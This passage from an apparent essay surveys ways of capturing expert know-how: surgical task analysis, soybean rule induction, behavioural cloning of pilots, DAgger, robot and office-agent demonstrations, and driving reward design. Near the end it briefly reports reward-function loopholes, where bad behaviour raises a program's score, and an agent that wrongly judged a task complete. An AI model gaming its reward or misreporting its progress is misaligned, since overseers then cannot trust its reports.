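The teachers differed as well. The one who taught the new course was among the six surgeons the researchers had interviewed, and had reviewed all the new material, which the other teacher had not seen. Campbell and colleagues matched the two for experience and teaching ratings, but with one teacher per course they couldn't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the material. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, raise a related problem with earlier trials of this kind: the courses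 differed in their instructional design as well as in the source of their content. For example, a clear practice aid might help learners even if its author had copied it from a textbook.

The knowledge test should have shown the benefit of recovering omitted decisions most clearly, because its open questions were about what to do and decide in a given case. With 26 learners, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. The reporting is also careless. The mean of 18.17 is higher than the 17 points available on the matching test before the course, and a table of confidence scores lists 10 and 21 learners instead of 12 and 14. The trial is reasonable evidence that the new course as a whole was better at teaching its own checklist, but weak evidence that the interviews were the reason.

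### Where the 70% figure comes from

People who promote cognitive task analysis often say that experts leave out 70% of what they do. Yates, Feldon and Clark make a narrower claim in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a description of a training course. They say that when experts describe a complex task, they leave out about 70% of the decisions they make while doing it.

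The number appears to come from a study of an emergency operation to insert a temporary tube, or shunt, into a damaged artery in the thigh. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked four surgeons to describe the operation from memory and five to describe it with instruments and visual aids in front of them, and gave a tenth a structured interview. The unaided surgeons omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. An eleventh surgeon approved the procedure drawn from the interview. If that procedure was also the standard for judging completeness, the tenth surgeon's description was bound to look complete.

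The same paper contains a second 70% figure that is easy to confuse with the first. Clark and colleagues found that descriptions from the interview were about 70% more complete and accurate than the unaided ones. For example, if an unaided description covered 40% of the steps, one that was 70% more complete would cover 68%.

The later cricothyrotomy study found 73% of decisions missing, and the colonoscopy surgeons omitted between 57% and 75%. Three studies with similar results are better than one, but they come from overlapping groups of researchers using much the same method, and together they tested fewer than twenty surgeons. Small samples are normal in this work because each interview takes so long to analyse, but larger ones are possible. Militello, Salwei and colleagues adapted the methods to a study of 102 anaesthetists, described in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use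 in a Large Sample Simulation*. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from two societies of surgeons, recommends interviews that typically involve more than 15 experts and take three to six months.

On this evidence, a surgeon who describes an operation unaided can be expected to omit more than half of the decisions, and probably a larger share of the decisions than of the actions. It is reasonable to expect similar omissions from an expert who writes instructions for an AI agent, and to ask at each step what they check and what would make them do something else. The figure of about 70% comes from three operations, though, and may not hold in accounting or programming. The omitted decisions can be put into words, since the researchers could count a decision as missing only if another surgeon, or the same one under questioning,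 had described it.

The percentage also gives every omission the same weight. On the colonoscopy checklist, a surgeon loses as much for not mentioning an optional drug as for not explaining how to judge how much force is safe when pushing the camera.

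## Soybean disease: rules an expert states against rules learned from cases

Surgeons who describe an operation leave out many of the decisions they make whenever they operate. So another way to learn what experts know is to collect their decisions and have a program work out rules that produce the same ones. *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980, reprinted 1999) describes an early test of this idea on soybean diseases.

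They compared two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 diseases. Plant pathologists dictated the first set. A program produced the second from 290 plants with known diagnoses, a process called induction. Both sets then had to diagnose 340 other plants. Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, give the results:

| | Dictated rules | Induced rules |
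|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease ranked first or listed as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Alternative diagnoses per plant | 2.9 | 2.64 |

The dictated rules failed to put the right disease first for 96 plants, and the induced rules failed for only 8.

### How the dictated rules worked

Both sets of rules used the same kind of information about each plant. *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the notes to a public copy of the data, lists 35 features, including the month, the rainfall, the size of any leaf spots and the condition of the seeds.

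The pathologists' rules divided the signs of a disease into significant and confirmatory ones. For powdery mildew, the significant signs were that it was August or September, the leaves were abnormal, and mildew was growing on their upper surface. The confirmatory signs were below-normal rainfall and a temperature that was normal or higher. The program scored each disease by this formula:

score = 0.8 × (share of significant signs present) + 0.2 × (share of confirmatory signs present)

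Michalski and colleagues work through the example of a plant seen in August, with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves and normal rainfall and temperature. It meets all three significant conditions for powdery mildew and one of the two confirmatory conditions, so its score for that disease is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. For downy mildew, it meets six of the seven significant conditions and half of the confirmatory ones, which gives 0.79. The program ranked the disease with the highest score first and listed any other within 0.2 of it as an alternative, so it would diagnose powdery mildew and also list downy mildew.

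The condition the plant fails requires downy mildew on the lower surface of the leaf. This is the clearest difference between the two diseases in these rules, but because it is one of seven conditions, failing it lowers the score by only 0.11. A pathologist looking at the plant would presumably give it much more weight.

### How the program learned its rules

The induction program belonged to a family called AQ. As Metfessel and O'Rorke (1990) explain in *An Overview of Some Recent Machine Learning Research and Applications*, AQ builds a description outwards from cases of a disease while avoiding cases of anything else. In outline:

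1. Take one plant with the disease and treat all its features as conditions.
2. Drop or loosen conditions, as long as the rule does not start to cover a plant with a different disease.
3. Keep the best rule found this way and set aside the plants it covers.
4. If some plants with the disease are left over, start again from one of them and join the new rule to the old one with "or".

Four invented plants are enough to see how this works.

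| Plant | Leaves | Seeds | Seed size | Seed colour | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | normal | abnormal | normal | purple | purple seed stain |
| B | abnormal | abnormal | normal | unchanged | downy mildew |
| C | normal | normal | normal | unchanged | charcoal rot |
| D | normal | abnormal | small | unchanged | anthracnose |

The program starts with four conditions that describe plant A. It can drop the colour, because the leaves still rule out B, the condition of the seeds rules out C, and their size rules out D. It can't drop anything more without also matching one of the other plants. The resulting rule for purple seed stain doesn't mention purple. But the program could also have kept the colour and dropped the other three conditions. Both rules fit all four plants, so which one the program produces depends on how it was designed, for example whether it favours shorter rules.

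In the 1983 system, the rule learned from cases for purple seed stain has two alternatives. One has eight conditions, including discoloured seeds. The other has three: normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size. The shorter one works as long as no other disease in the collection has that combination. If a new disease turned the seeds green but left their size and the leaves normal, the plant would still fit the rule.

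### A way around the bottleneck

The result suggested that experts' decisions can contain knowledge missing from their statements. Michie (1985) argued in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that this offered a way around Feigenbaum's bottleneck. He pointed out that experts train apprentices mostly by presenting a well-chosen series of examples rather than reciting rules, and that a program that could learn from examples could be taught the same way. He also thought that the more complex a skill is, the less of it an expert can put into words. Engineers later applied the idea to continuous skills such as flying by recording what pilots did, and AI companies now train language models on people's choices between answers.

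Michie describes an earlier version of the soybean experiment, first reported in *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning* (Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen, 1976), which the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen co-wrote. According to Michie, this version covered 19 diseases, with 307 plants to learn from and 376 to test on. Jacobsen's rules diagnosed 83% of the test plants correctly, and the induced rules got all but one right. Michie reports that Jacobsen then worked hard on his own rules and raised their accuracy to 93%, after which he gave up and adopted the program's rules as his reference.

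His revision recovered about 10 of the roughly 16 missing percentage points, so he could state much of what his first rules lacked once he had seen them fail. As with R1, mistakes brought this knowledge out. The thyroid experts who worked by correction did almost as well as the learning program ID3. The large gap in the soybean study is between induction and rules that experts dictate in advance.

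### What else could explain the gap

The induced rules still depended on knowledge the experts had stated. Somebody had to decide which 35 features to record and which values each could take, and Michie admitted that he knew of no source for this except a specialist. He thought it was an easy job, since specialists can say which measurements are relevant even when they can't state whole rules, and a program can ignore useless ones. But a program can't make up for a feature that nobody recorded. Before the induction started, the pathologists had already chosen a short list of things worth looking at in a sick plant, which may be the hardest part of the job.

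The list may also have handicapped the pathologists. Michalski and colleagues chose features for the 1983 system that a grower could observe without a microscope. A pathologist who normally uses one would have had to make up rules for diagnosing plants without it. The pathologists' rules also had to fit a notation of weights and averages that they would never have used. The researchers assumed the weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

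The results suggest that this notation made the dictated rules less accurate. When the rules did not rank the right disease first, they still listed it as an alternative in about nine-tenths of cases. The pathologists had apparently named signs that pointed to the right disease, but the formula often gave another disease a higher score. Some of the missing knowledge was therefore about how much weight each sign should have relative to the others. Experts may find these weights hard to state in any notation, but averaging made it impossible to say that one sign was decisive.

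It is also unclear whether the program learned only from the experts' judgement. Michalski and colleagues describe the training cases as diagnoses made by plant pathologists, while Michie calls them confirmed diagnoses. If someone had confirmed them in a laboratory, the program was also learning from the laboratory results. Michie mentions a student at Illinois who tried both kinds of training in a program to forecast the stock market. He trained it on what the market actually did and on a professional forecaster's past predictions, but only the predictions could show him what the forecaster knew.

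The diseases may have been easy to tell apart, too. *Large Soybean Database* reports that a quite different learning method scored 97.1% on the same split of 290 and 340 plants, and it cites a paper on why these data are so predictable. Learned rules had a smaller advantage in harder fields. Metfessel and O'Rorke describe a test on credit card applications in which ID3 and the lender's existing method were each right about 80% of the time, and an improved version of ID3 about 85%.

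Nobody seems to have been able to repeat the comparison exactly. Marion Edwards, at the University of Buckingham, tried around 1990 with the public data. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) relays her notes. She could not reproduce the published results for the pathologists' rules, even for simple ones. The public data differed from the original. In 144 cases it listed a plant as having a normal stem and also as having fallen over, which she traced to someone swapping the codes for "yes" and "no".

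Her notes also describe two odd rules about rainfall. The pathologists' rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases in the public data had above-normal rainfall. This looks like a mistake in writing down the rule, and it would have counted against the experts in the test. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule required normal or higher rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or lower. The public data fit the induced rule, with four cases below normal and six normal. But a second set of cases from Michalski fit the pathologists' rule, with nine normal and eight above normal. Edwards could not tell which rule was right.

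If the pathologists were right about the leaf spot, the program had learned a pattern that happened to hold in a few dry fields, and its rule would have failed in a wet year. The test couldn't have revealed this if the 340 test plants came from the same fields and seasons as the training plants.

None of this cancels the gap of 26 percentage points, and Jacobsen, who knew both sets of rules, chose the program's. But the study shows that induction beat one way of writing down what pathologists said, which is a narrower result than the study's reputation suggests.

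### Is an induced rule the expert's reason?

Bloomfield argued in *Capturing expertise by rule induction* that an induced rule may account for an expert's decisions without describing how the expert makes them, and that it may look reasonable to the expert and still be wrong. He also doubted that people who can't explain their expertise can choose a set of examples that covers it. With the software he studied, adding a single example could produce a rule that looked very different.

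He gave the program ten points on a graph, labelled "yes" if they lay on the line Y = X and "no" otherwise. The "yes" points were (1, 1), (3, 3), (6, 6) and (10, 10), and one of the "no" points was (8, 9). A person soon sees that the two numbers have to be equal for a "yes". The program could only compare one number at a time with a fixed value, so it divided the graph into rectangles. For example, the rule "if X is 7, 8 or 9, the answer is no" fits all ten points but gives the wrong answer for (8, 8).

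Bratko and Michie replied in *Some comments on rule induction*, where they disclosed that Michie was a director of the company that sold the software. They pointed out that the program would find the right rule if someone added a feature that records whether X equals Y, and that a person writing rules by hand would need the same feature. They also cited the soybean result as evidence that experts can supply good examples.

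They are right that this is a limit of the description, not of induction itself. But a person who knows that equality is the feature to add has already solved the problem. If an expert's tacit know-how consists of noticing something nobody has named, a program restricted to named features can only approximate it, though the approximation may be very accurate on familiar cases.

A grower in Illinois who wants a diagnosis needs only rules that work in Illinois, but anyone using the rules elsewhere needs to know what each condition stands for. Both sets of soybean rules used calendar months, and soybeans in Brazil grow at the opposite time of year. A pathologist would understand that August stands for a stage of growth and adjust, much as a doctor could drop MYCIN's travel requirement when the wind had carried the fungus to the patient. Neither set of rules includes anything that would lead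 a program to make this adjustment.

### Language models that read experts' decisions

Language models remove one of these limits because they can read a record of experts at work without a fixed list of features. Cho and colleagues' study of mathematics tutors is a modern counterpart to the soybean experiment. Novices who used a guide that a model inferred from tutors' conversations scored about half a point higher, out of ten, than those who used the guide based on interviews.

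The experiment was reasonably large, with 85 to 99 novices in each group, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. They also checked the scoring model against eight experienced tutors. The model and the tutors agreed fairly well on the overall ranking of replies (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and less well on usefulness (0.54).

However, the format of the guides mattered here too. The interview guide had three steps, and the model's successful guide had eight. Cho and colleagues also had the model write a three-step guide from the same conversations. Novices who used it scored 0.46 points below the experts, almost the same as the 0.43 for the interview guide. So when both guides had three steps, the experts' behaviour was no better a source than their own explanations. A free format was not enough by itself either, because the nine-step guide the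 model wrote without the conversations did no better.

The result may also have depended on the wording of one document, since all the novices in a group used the same guide. The successful guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, while the last few steps of the guide written without conversations told them to think about the child's confidence and choose a supportive tone. A novice can follow the first instruction immediately but has to work out what a supportive tone means. About 60% of replies from the group with the successful guide began with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% from the other group.

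Cho and colleagues also had the model write replies itself, using either its own guides, which were based on the conversations, or general tutoring tips from two university websites. Overall scores did not differ significantly. The tips did at least as well on caring, but the guides did better on usefulness, by 0.4 and 0.6 points. This suggests that the model learned mostly about teaching mathematics from the experts, and that it's possible to learn that tutors should be encouraging without studying experts. The novices' half-point gain was mostly in caring, so it is weak evidence that the model had uncovered something the experts could not put into words.

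Cho and colleagues argue that the model learned how experts decide, not just their style, because guides based on one to three conversations led to worse and less consistent replies than guides based on many. But more examples would also help a model pick up a style, so this doesn't settle the question. They also found that Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from the conversations.

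The soybean program checked every rule against plants with other diseases and rejected any rule that covered them. The language model wrote its guide without a comparable check. The researchers then scored how good the resulting replies were, not how closely they matched what the experts did, so the guide could score well without describing how the experts think.

A better test of the description would be to hide some of the experts' replies and check if someone with the guide can predict whether the expert gave a hint, asked a question or explained the concept. Even accurate predictions would not show which details the experts were responding to. Researchers could find out by changing one detail at a time and asking the expert to decide again. For example, they could show a tutor the same wrong answer from a child who sounds bored and from one who sounds upset, or show a pathologist the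 same soybeans with a green stain instead of a purple one.

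## Flight simulators: copying a skill from demonstrations

A plant pathologist gives each sick plant one diagnosis, which is easy to record. A pilot makes hundreds of small movements in a single flight and could not list them afterwards. A flight simulator can record them all, though, along with what the aircraft was doing at the time. Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, used such recordings to build an autopilot. (One of the colleagues was Michie, who had recommended learning from examples as a way around Feigenbaum's bottleneck.)

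The method, called behavioural cloning, trains a program to predict which action the demonstrator took in each situation and then take that action itself. The autopilot flew from take-off to landing this way, sometimes more smoothly than the people it had copied. But it could fail completely in situations the recordings did not cover. Robots and computer-use agents trained on demonstrations still have this problem.

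### Ninety recorded flights

*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the experiment, in which three people each flew the same course 30 times. They took off and climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned left to head back, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. Whenever a pilot moved the stick or changed the thrust or flaps, the simulator saved 20 values, such as the aircraft's height, speed, heading and angle of bank. Each flight produced up to 1,000 of these records, for a total of about 90,000.

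A program called C4.5, the successor to ID3, turned the records into decision trees, which are nested if-then tests. The researchers worked as follows:

1. They kept each pilot's records separate, because people fly the same course in different ways. For example, one pilot may hold the plane level with the throttle and another with the elevators, which tilt the nose up or down.
2. They divided the records into the seven stages of the flight.
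3. For each stage, they had C4.5 learn four trees, one each for the elevators, the rollers (which bank the plane), the thrust and the flaps. This makes 28 trees per pilot.
4. They cut back the branches of the trees, a step called pruning, until the autopilot lost control of the plane. They kept the smallest trees that still worked.

In the left turn, for example, a simplified version of the rollers rule banks the plane to the left until it tilts far enough. The elevator rule pulls the nose up gently when the plane is banked, and harder when the bank is steep. Neither rule refers to the other, but the second responds to the banking that the first causes, so together they produce a coordinated turn. A pilot could probably have explained that you pull back as you bank, but probably not how much.

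The researchers supplied the parts of the task that people could easily state. They divided the flight into stages, chose what to record, and hand-coded the switch from one stage to the next. C4.5 only had to learn to handle the controls, which the pilots would have found hardest to describe.

The researchers also had to guess what each movement was a response to. Pilots take at least a second to react to something sudden, and they often anticipate where the plane will be and prepare a movement for it. Bain and Sammut admit there is no way to know what the pilot was responding to. The simulator simply paired each movement with the state of the plane a set time earlier.

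### Smoother than the pilots, but brittle

The recordings included many pointless movements, as well as corrections the pilots made after a moment's inattention. C4.5's pruning apparently removed most of these, because they were too irregular to fit a simple rule. The autopilot kept the pilot's usual response to each situation and applied it every time. Michie and two colleagues had already noticed this "clean-up effect" in 1990. A later autopilot for a simulated F-16 fighter controlled the plane more tightly than the person whose flights it had learned from.

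Pruning can only remove inconsistent faults. If a pilot always comes in to land a little too fast, the autopilot will learn to do the same. Pruning may also have done harm here, because the corrections it removed could have been the only examples of a pilot getting back on course.

Bain and Sammut report that such clones coped badly with disturbances and changes in the starting conditions, and could fail entirely outside the recorded range. They attribute this to the clones' lack of goals. The take-off rule, for instance, pulls back on the stick if the plane is moving and its nose is not yet high enough. It does not include the aim of reaching 2,000 feet, so it provides no alternative if the usual movement doesn't make the plane climb.

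One remedy was to go back to asking the expert, but for something easier to state. Bain and Sammut describe Stirling's method, in which the expert rates from 0 to 1 how strongly each control affects each goal. A planning program uses these ratings to work out what to do in every combination of small errors, large errors and broken controls, and C4.5 then condenses the plans into rules. The resulting controller can handle a broken control even if nobody has demonstrated flying with one.

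### How small mistakes add up

A clone that drifts slightly off course meets situations that differ slightly from the recordings, where it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (complete failure). In the situations that the expert meets, the clone chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. Then

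clone's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the extra term is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This is the highest possible total cost, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the clone agrees with the expert 99% of the time. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, we would expect only one mistake in the whole run.

This is the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a milder example, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Suppose a program has to write 100 As by copying the previous letter, but 1% of the time it writes B after an A, or A after a B. After its first slip, it keeps copying the B until it slips again. The chance that a letter is wrong is 1% for the first, 9% for the tenth, 32% for the fiftieth and 43%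 for the hundredth. On average, about 29 of the 100 letters are wrong.

### An expert who corrects the clone's own runs

The solution that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form it goes like this:

1. The expert does the task, and a program learns to copy the recordings.
2. The program does the task itself. For each situation it gets into, the expert supplies the action that they would have taken.
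3. The researchers add these answers to all the earlier data and train the program again.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the version that does best.

The program now learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to, and the bound on the extra cost falls from T²ε to roughly uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the program meets, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within one step, u is 1 and the extra cost is at most about 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. If recovery takes the equivalent of five steps, the bound is about 5.

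But if a single mistake can ruin the whole run, as when a plane crashes, u can be as high as 100 and the bound is 100 again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) confirms that in the worst case, consulting the expert in this way is no better than plain cloning. The comparison also slightly favors DAgger, because a program that has strayed off course may well have an error rate above 0.01.

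Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which also used one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

Their other game, Super Mario Bros., shows the gap in the recordings even more clearly. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The clone sometimes ended up right against one, where it had no example to follow, and it often stayed stuck there. With DAgger, it got stuck in early rounds, received the right answers and learned to free itself. (The expert in this game was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so it had no trouble giving answers for any situation.)

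DAgger's benefit depends on how much one mistake leads to others. Ross and colleagues also tested it on a program that read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous prediction as one input among many. DAgger raised the program's accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%.

Experts know how to recover from mistakes, but they rarely demonstrate it because they rarely make those mistakes. As with R1, the solution is to show the expert what the program did wrong. But supplying a steering angle for a kart that someone else is driving is harder than commenting on a finished computer configuration, because drivers normally adjust their steering by feel during a turn, and here they would have to choose an angle without seeing its effect. For somatic skills, it may be better to let the expert take the controls.

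### What the expert was paying attention to

Recordings also don't show what prompted the expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two programs that learn to drive from the same film. One version shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the other, the dashboard is covered. Both programs learn to predict the recorded braking accurately. When they drive, the program trained without the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, but the one trained with it brakes only when the light is on, so it never starts to brake.

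To test this, de Haan and colleagues showed the learning program the previous action in five simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, it appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. The demonstrator often repeats an action several times, so a program that copies the number can predict recordings well and still play badly. With the number visible, the program predicted new recordings of the demonstrator more accurately but scored worse when it played.

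They had planted that clue, but a similar problem arises with information that a designer would naturally include. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another group's results from a realistic driving game, comparing a clone that could see the car's recent path with one that could not. The clone that could see the path was better at predicting recorded driving, but when it drove, it went only about half as far (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30).

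So a developer can't detect this fault by checking the clone against more recordings of the same kind, because the clone with the fault will do better on that check than the clone without it.

To fix this, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then looked for the subset that led to good results. They described the Pong screen with 30 numbers, which have over a billion subsets, so they tried a sample and used the scores to estimate which inputs helped. The method kept the ball and the paddles and ignored the planted number. In two simpler tasks, it needed only tens of trial runs.

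They also tried asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets led to different actions. This worked in the two simple tasks but not in the video games. Both methods required something besides the recordings, either a score for each run or an expert to ask.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved. Some driving programs learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and some robots tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Researchers have found a fix for each case, but nobody has shown that a fix for one case works in another. They also disagree about the cause. At least one earlier paper attributed these failures to the clone drifting into unfamiliar situations rather than to confusion about causes. The two explanations are compatible, since the brake light would be a good guide if the expert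 were still driving.

### Robots trained on demonstrations

People now record robot demonstrations mostly by teleoperation, moving the robot's arms themselves by remote control. How many recordings a robot needs depends on the task and on who makes them. In a simulated task, *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) reports these success rates:

| Operator | Demonstrations | Success |
|---|---|---|
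| Proficient | 36 | 33% |
| Proficient | 90 | 70% |
| Proficient | 180 | 88% |
| Better operators from a mixed group | 90 | 61% |
| Worse operators from the same group | 90 | 42% |

These are the best rates at any point in training, and some come from a single training run. The margins of error for the last two rows overlap slightly, but those rows suggest that the clean-up effect has limits, because clones of less skilled people were less skilled too.

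More demonstrations don't always help. *FetchMan* (2026) used 150,000 computer-generated demonstrations, about 650 hours, of a humanoid robot picking up a bowl, but the robot's success rate stopped improving after the first 50,000. Training by trial and error, with a reward for success, then raised it. Trial and error worked much less well when the robot had started from only 5,000 demonstrations. In a version with several objects, the success rate peaked at nearly 40% with copying alone, and trial and error raised it to about 62%.

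*RaC* (2025) addresses the lack of recoveries in demonstrations. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes over, steers it back to a familiar position and then completes the step correctly. As in DAgger, the expert provides corrections in situations the robot reaches on its own, but here the expert also controls the robot. The paper reports that training on these interventions improved performance and required less data than adding further perfect demonstrations. It also argues that interventions are more effective than asking people to stage failures.

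Robots vary widely in how well they cope with new conditions. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a general robot model that its developers trained further on 22.9 hours of teleoperated demonstrations with a two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 88.6% of attempts in familiar conditions and 87.5% in unfamiliar ones, which included a disco light. Between the same two conditions, the success rate of a second model fell from 42.9% to 37.5%, and that of a third fell from 20.0% to 0%.

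*Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) tested another two-armed system with changed lighting, clutter and new objects. It succeeded in 286 of 459 attempts, or 62.3%. The paper's reported improvements over two earlier methods imply that those methods succeeded in about 25% and 29% of attempts.

The Qwen robot coped with changes to the scene, unlike the clones in the 1992 autopilot work, which failed after small changes. Its 22.9 hours of recordings are unlikely to have included much disco lighting, so its steadiness probably came mostly from earlier training. The tests had only 5 to 10 attempts per task. They changed how the scene looked but kept the goal and the way to reach it much the same, so they don't show what the robot would do in a situation where a person would have changed the plan.

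### Agents that learn from recorded office work

Current models already know how to use common software, so demonstrations for computer-use agents serve more to show how a particular person or company does things. *Work2Skill* (2026) gives the example of the request "submit my reimbursement", which doesn't specify which internal website to use, which receipts to attach or what to check first.

For that study, people recorded themselves doing 350 computer tasks, about eight and a half hours of work. The recorder captured the screen, the mouse and keyboard input, and where possible the name of each button or field. A language model wrote a guide to the task from each recording, replacing details such as names and dates with general descriptions. An agent then attempted the task using the guide but not the recording.

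Of the 350 tasks, 64 involved a particular user's files and accounts. The researchers also wrote an altered version of each of these, such as a flight booking with a different destination, date and seat. The agents had to do the altered tasks using the guides to the original ones. The table shows how many tasks out of 64 each model fully completed, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Original tasks, no guide | Original tasks, with guide | Altered tasks, no guide | Altered tasks, with guide |
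|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 31 | 24 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 32 | 29 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6 | 13 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The guides helped all four models, even when the task details changed. They helped less on 286 more general computer tasks, where Opus 4.8 rose only from 78.0% to 79.4%. This fits the idea that the recordings mainly supplied local knowledge the models lacked. Even with a guide to the exact task, the best model failed to complete half of the 64 original tasks. Newer models have since overtaken all four. The altered tasks stayed within the same application, so they are only a mild test of unfamiliar conditions.

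In one task, the agent had to book a restaurant for ten people, check three fallback restaurants before confirming, and save two favourites. The guide told it to leave the final confirmation until it had dealt with the fallbacks, and to recheck fields that might reset when it moved between pages, a risk few people would think to mention. The agent met all eight requirements with this guide, but scored 55 out of 100 with guides that two other methods produced from the same recording.

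The results also depended on what the recorder captured and which model interpreted the recording. When the researchers withheld the still images, the keystrokes or the names of the buttons, GPT-5.5 completed between 9 and 14 fewer of the 64 tasks. It completed 31 tasks with its own guides but only 25 with guides that the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B had written from the same recordings. A model must already know enough to understand a recording before it can use it, much as a visitor to a laser laboratory had to know some physics.

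*UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent, gives the agent a demonstration divided into subtasks, each with a goal and a way to tell when it is complete. If the demonstration and the live screen differ, the agent is supposed to go by the screen. The early clones had no goals, and *UI-Mate* partly fixes this, although a model has to infer the goals from the recording.

In one of its tests, the agent had to use game-making software to set which bullet a character fires. Without a demonstration, the agent chose the right file but attached it to one copy of the character in the current level. The demonstrator had opened the reusable template so that the change would apply to every copy. The two operations look almost identical on screen, and the agent considered the task complete. With the demonstration, the agent changed the template.

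The overall gain on ten such tasks was small, from 76.8% to 81.2%. Scores rose on four tasks, fell on three and were already perfect on the other three. The agent received online tutorials as well as the human recordings, so the tutorials may explain some of the gain. On 33 office tasks, a single demonstration raised full success from 17.2% to 35.4%, but those demonstrations came from a stronger agent rather than a person.

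In all these tests, the demonstration showed the same task the agent had to do. UI-Mate's developers also collected 45 human recordings of related but different tasks. They tried ten of them, found the results too unstable to report as a main result, and describe this kind of transfer as an open problem. In another set of 30 tasks, a demonstration of the same task made the agent worse at four. The developers suggest this may happen when the agent misapplies a step or when the step conflicts with what is on the screen.

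*Instruction Agent* (2025) reports that its agent completed 60% of 20 tasks after people recorded a demonstration of each one. The researchers chose only tasks that several leading agents had all failed, so comparing this result with the other agents' 0% exaggerates the benefit. But the result does show that a step-by-step description of what a person did was enough for 12 of the tasks.

### Which tacit know-how demonstrations carry

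Demonstrations work best for somatic tacit knowledge, the kind held in the body and brain. The pilots in 1992 could not have stated the numbers in the decision trees, but recordings of their flights supplied them.

The recording has to capture the skill, however. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, mentions how firmly to grasp a wet cup as something that is hard to specify but that demonstrations can convey. That is true if the equipment measures the force of the grip, which an ordinary video does not show.

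A recording captures relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but don't, when it affects what they visibly do. For example, it shows which website the company uses for expenses, even if nobody thought to mention it. But it doesn't show the reasons for what people do. If a clerk attaches three receipts, the recording doesn't show whether three is a rule, a coincidence or the clerk's own habit. It also leaves out the options the clerk considered and decided against, and what the clerk would have done if the website had rejected the claim.

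Demonstrations convey collective tacit knowledge least well. A film of someone cycling through Amsterdam contains many good judgements about other people on the road, and a program trained on enough such films might ride well there. But the films would be a poor guide to cycling in Delhi, and a program trained only on them might ride no more cautiously there than in Amsterdam. A cyclist who moved to Delhi would notice how other people reacted and gradually adjust.

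Some of what is missing from the demonstrations is easy to get while the expert is still available. Instead of recording the same task a tenth time, the expert can let the agent try it, take over when it goes wrong, and immediately say what made them step in, before they forget.

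## Self-driving cars: writing a reward function for good driving

A recording of a drive shows what the driver did, but not what the driver was trying to achieve. Developers can instead write the aim as a reward function and let a program learn by trial and error in a simulator which behaviour scores highest. With this method, called reinforcement learning, developers do not have to ask drivers how they steer, but they still have to define good driving. Most adults can drive, and passengers notice bad driving immediately, but few could write a formula that distinguishes good driving from bad.

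In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined how researchers had tried to write reward functions for driving. They collected 19 papers, including every one on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail and had to write to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers fully described its training problem.

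### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for reward functions. The number of functions varies from check to check because some checks needed details that the researchers had for only some of the papers.

| Check | What it looks for | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | points for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 |
| Wrong order | a higher score for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
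| Risk tolerance | acceptance of more crashes than people would accept | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | bad behaviour that raises the score | one example |
| Missing terms | outcomes that matter but don't affect the score | no count |
| Redundant terms | the same outcome counted twice | no count |
| Trial and error | weights adjusted until the program drove well | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | missing details of the training problem | 9 of 10 |

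Failing one of the last four is only a warning sign.

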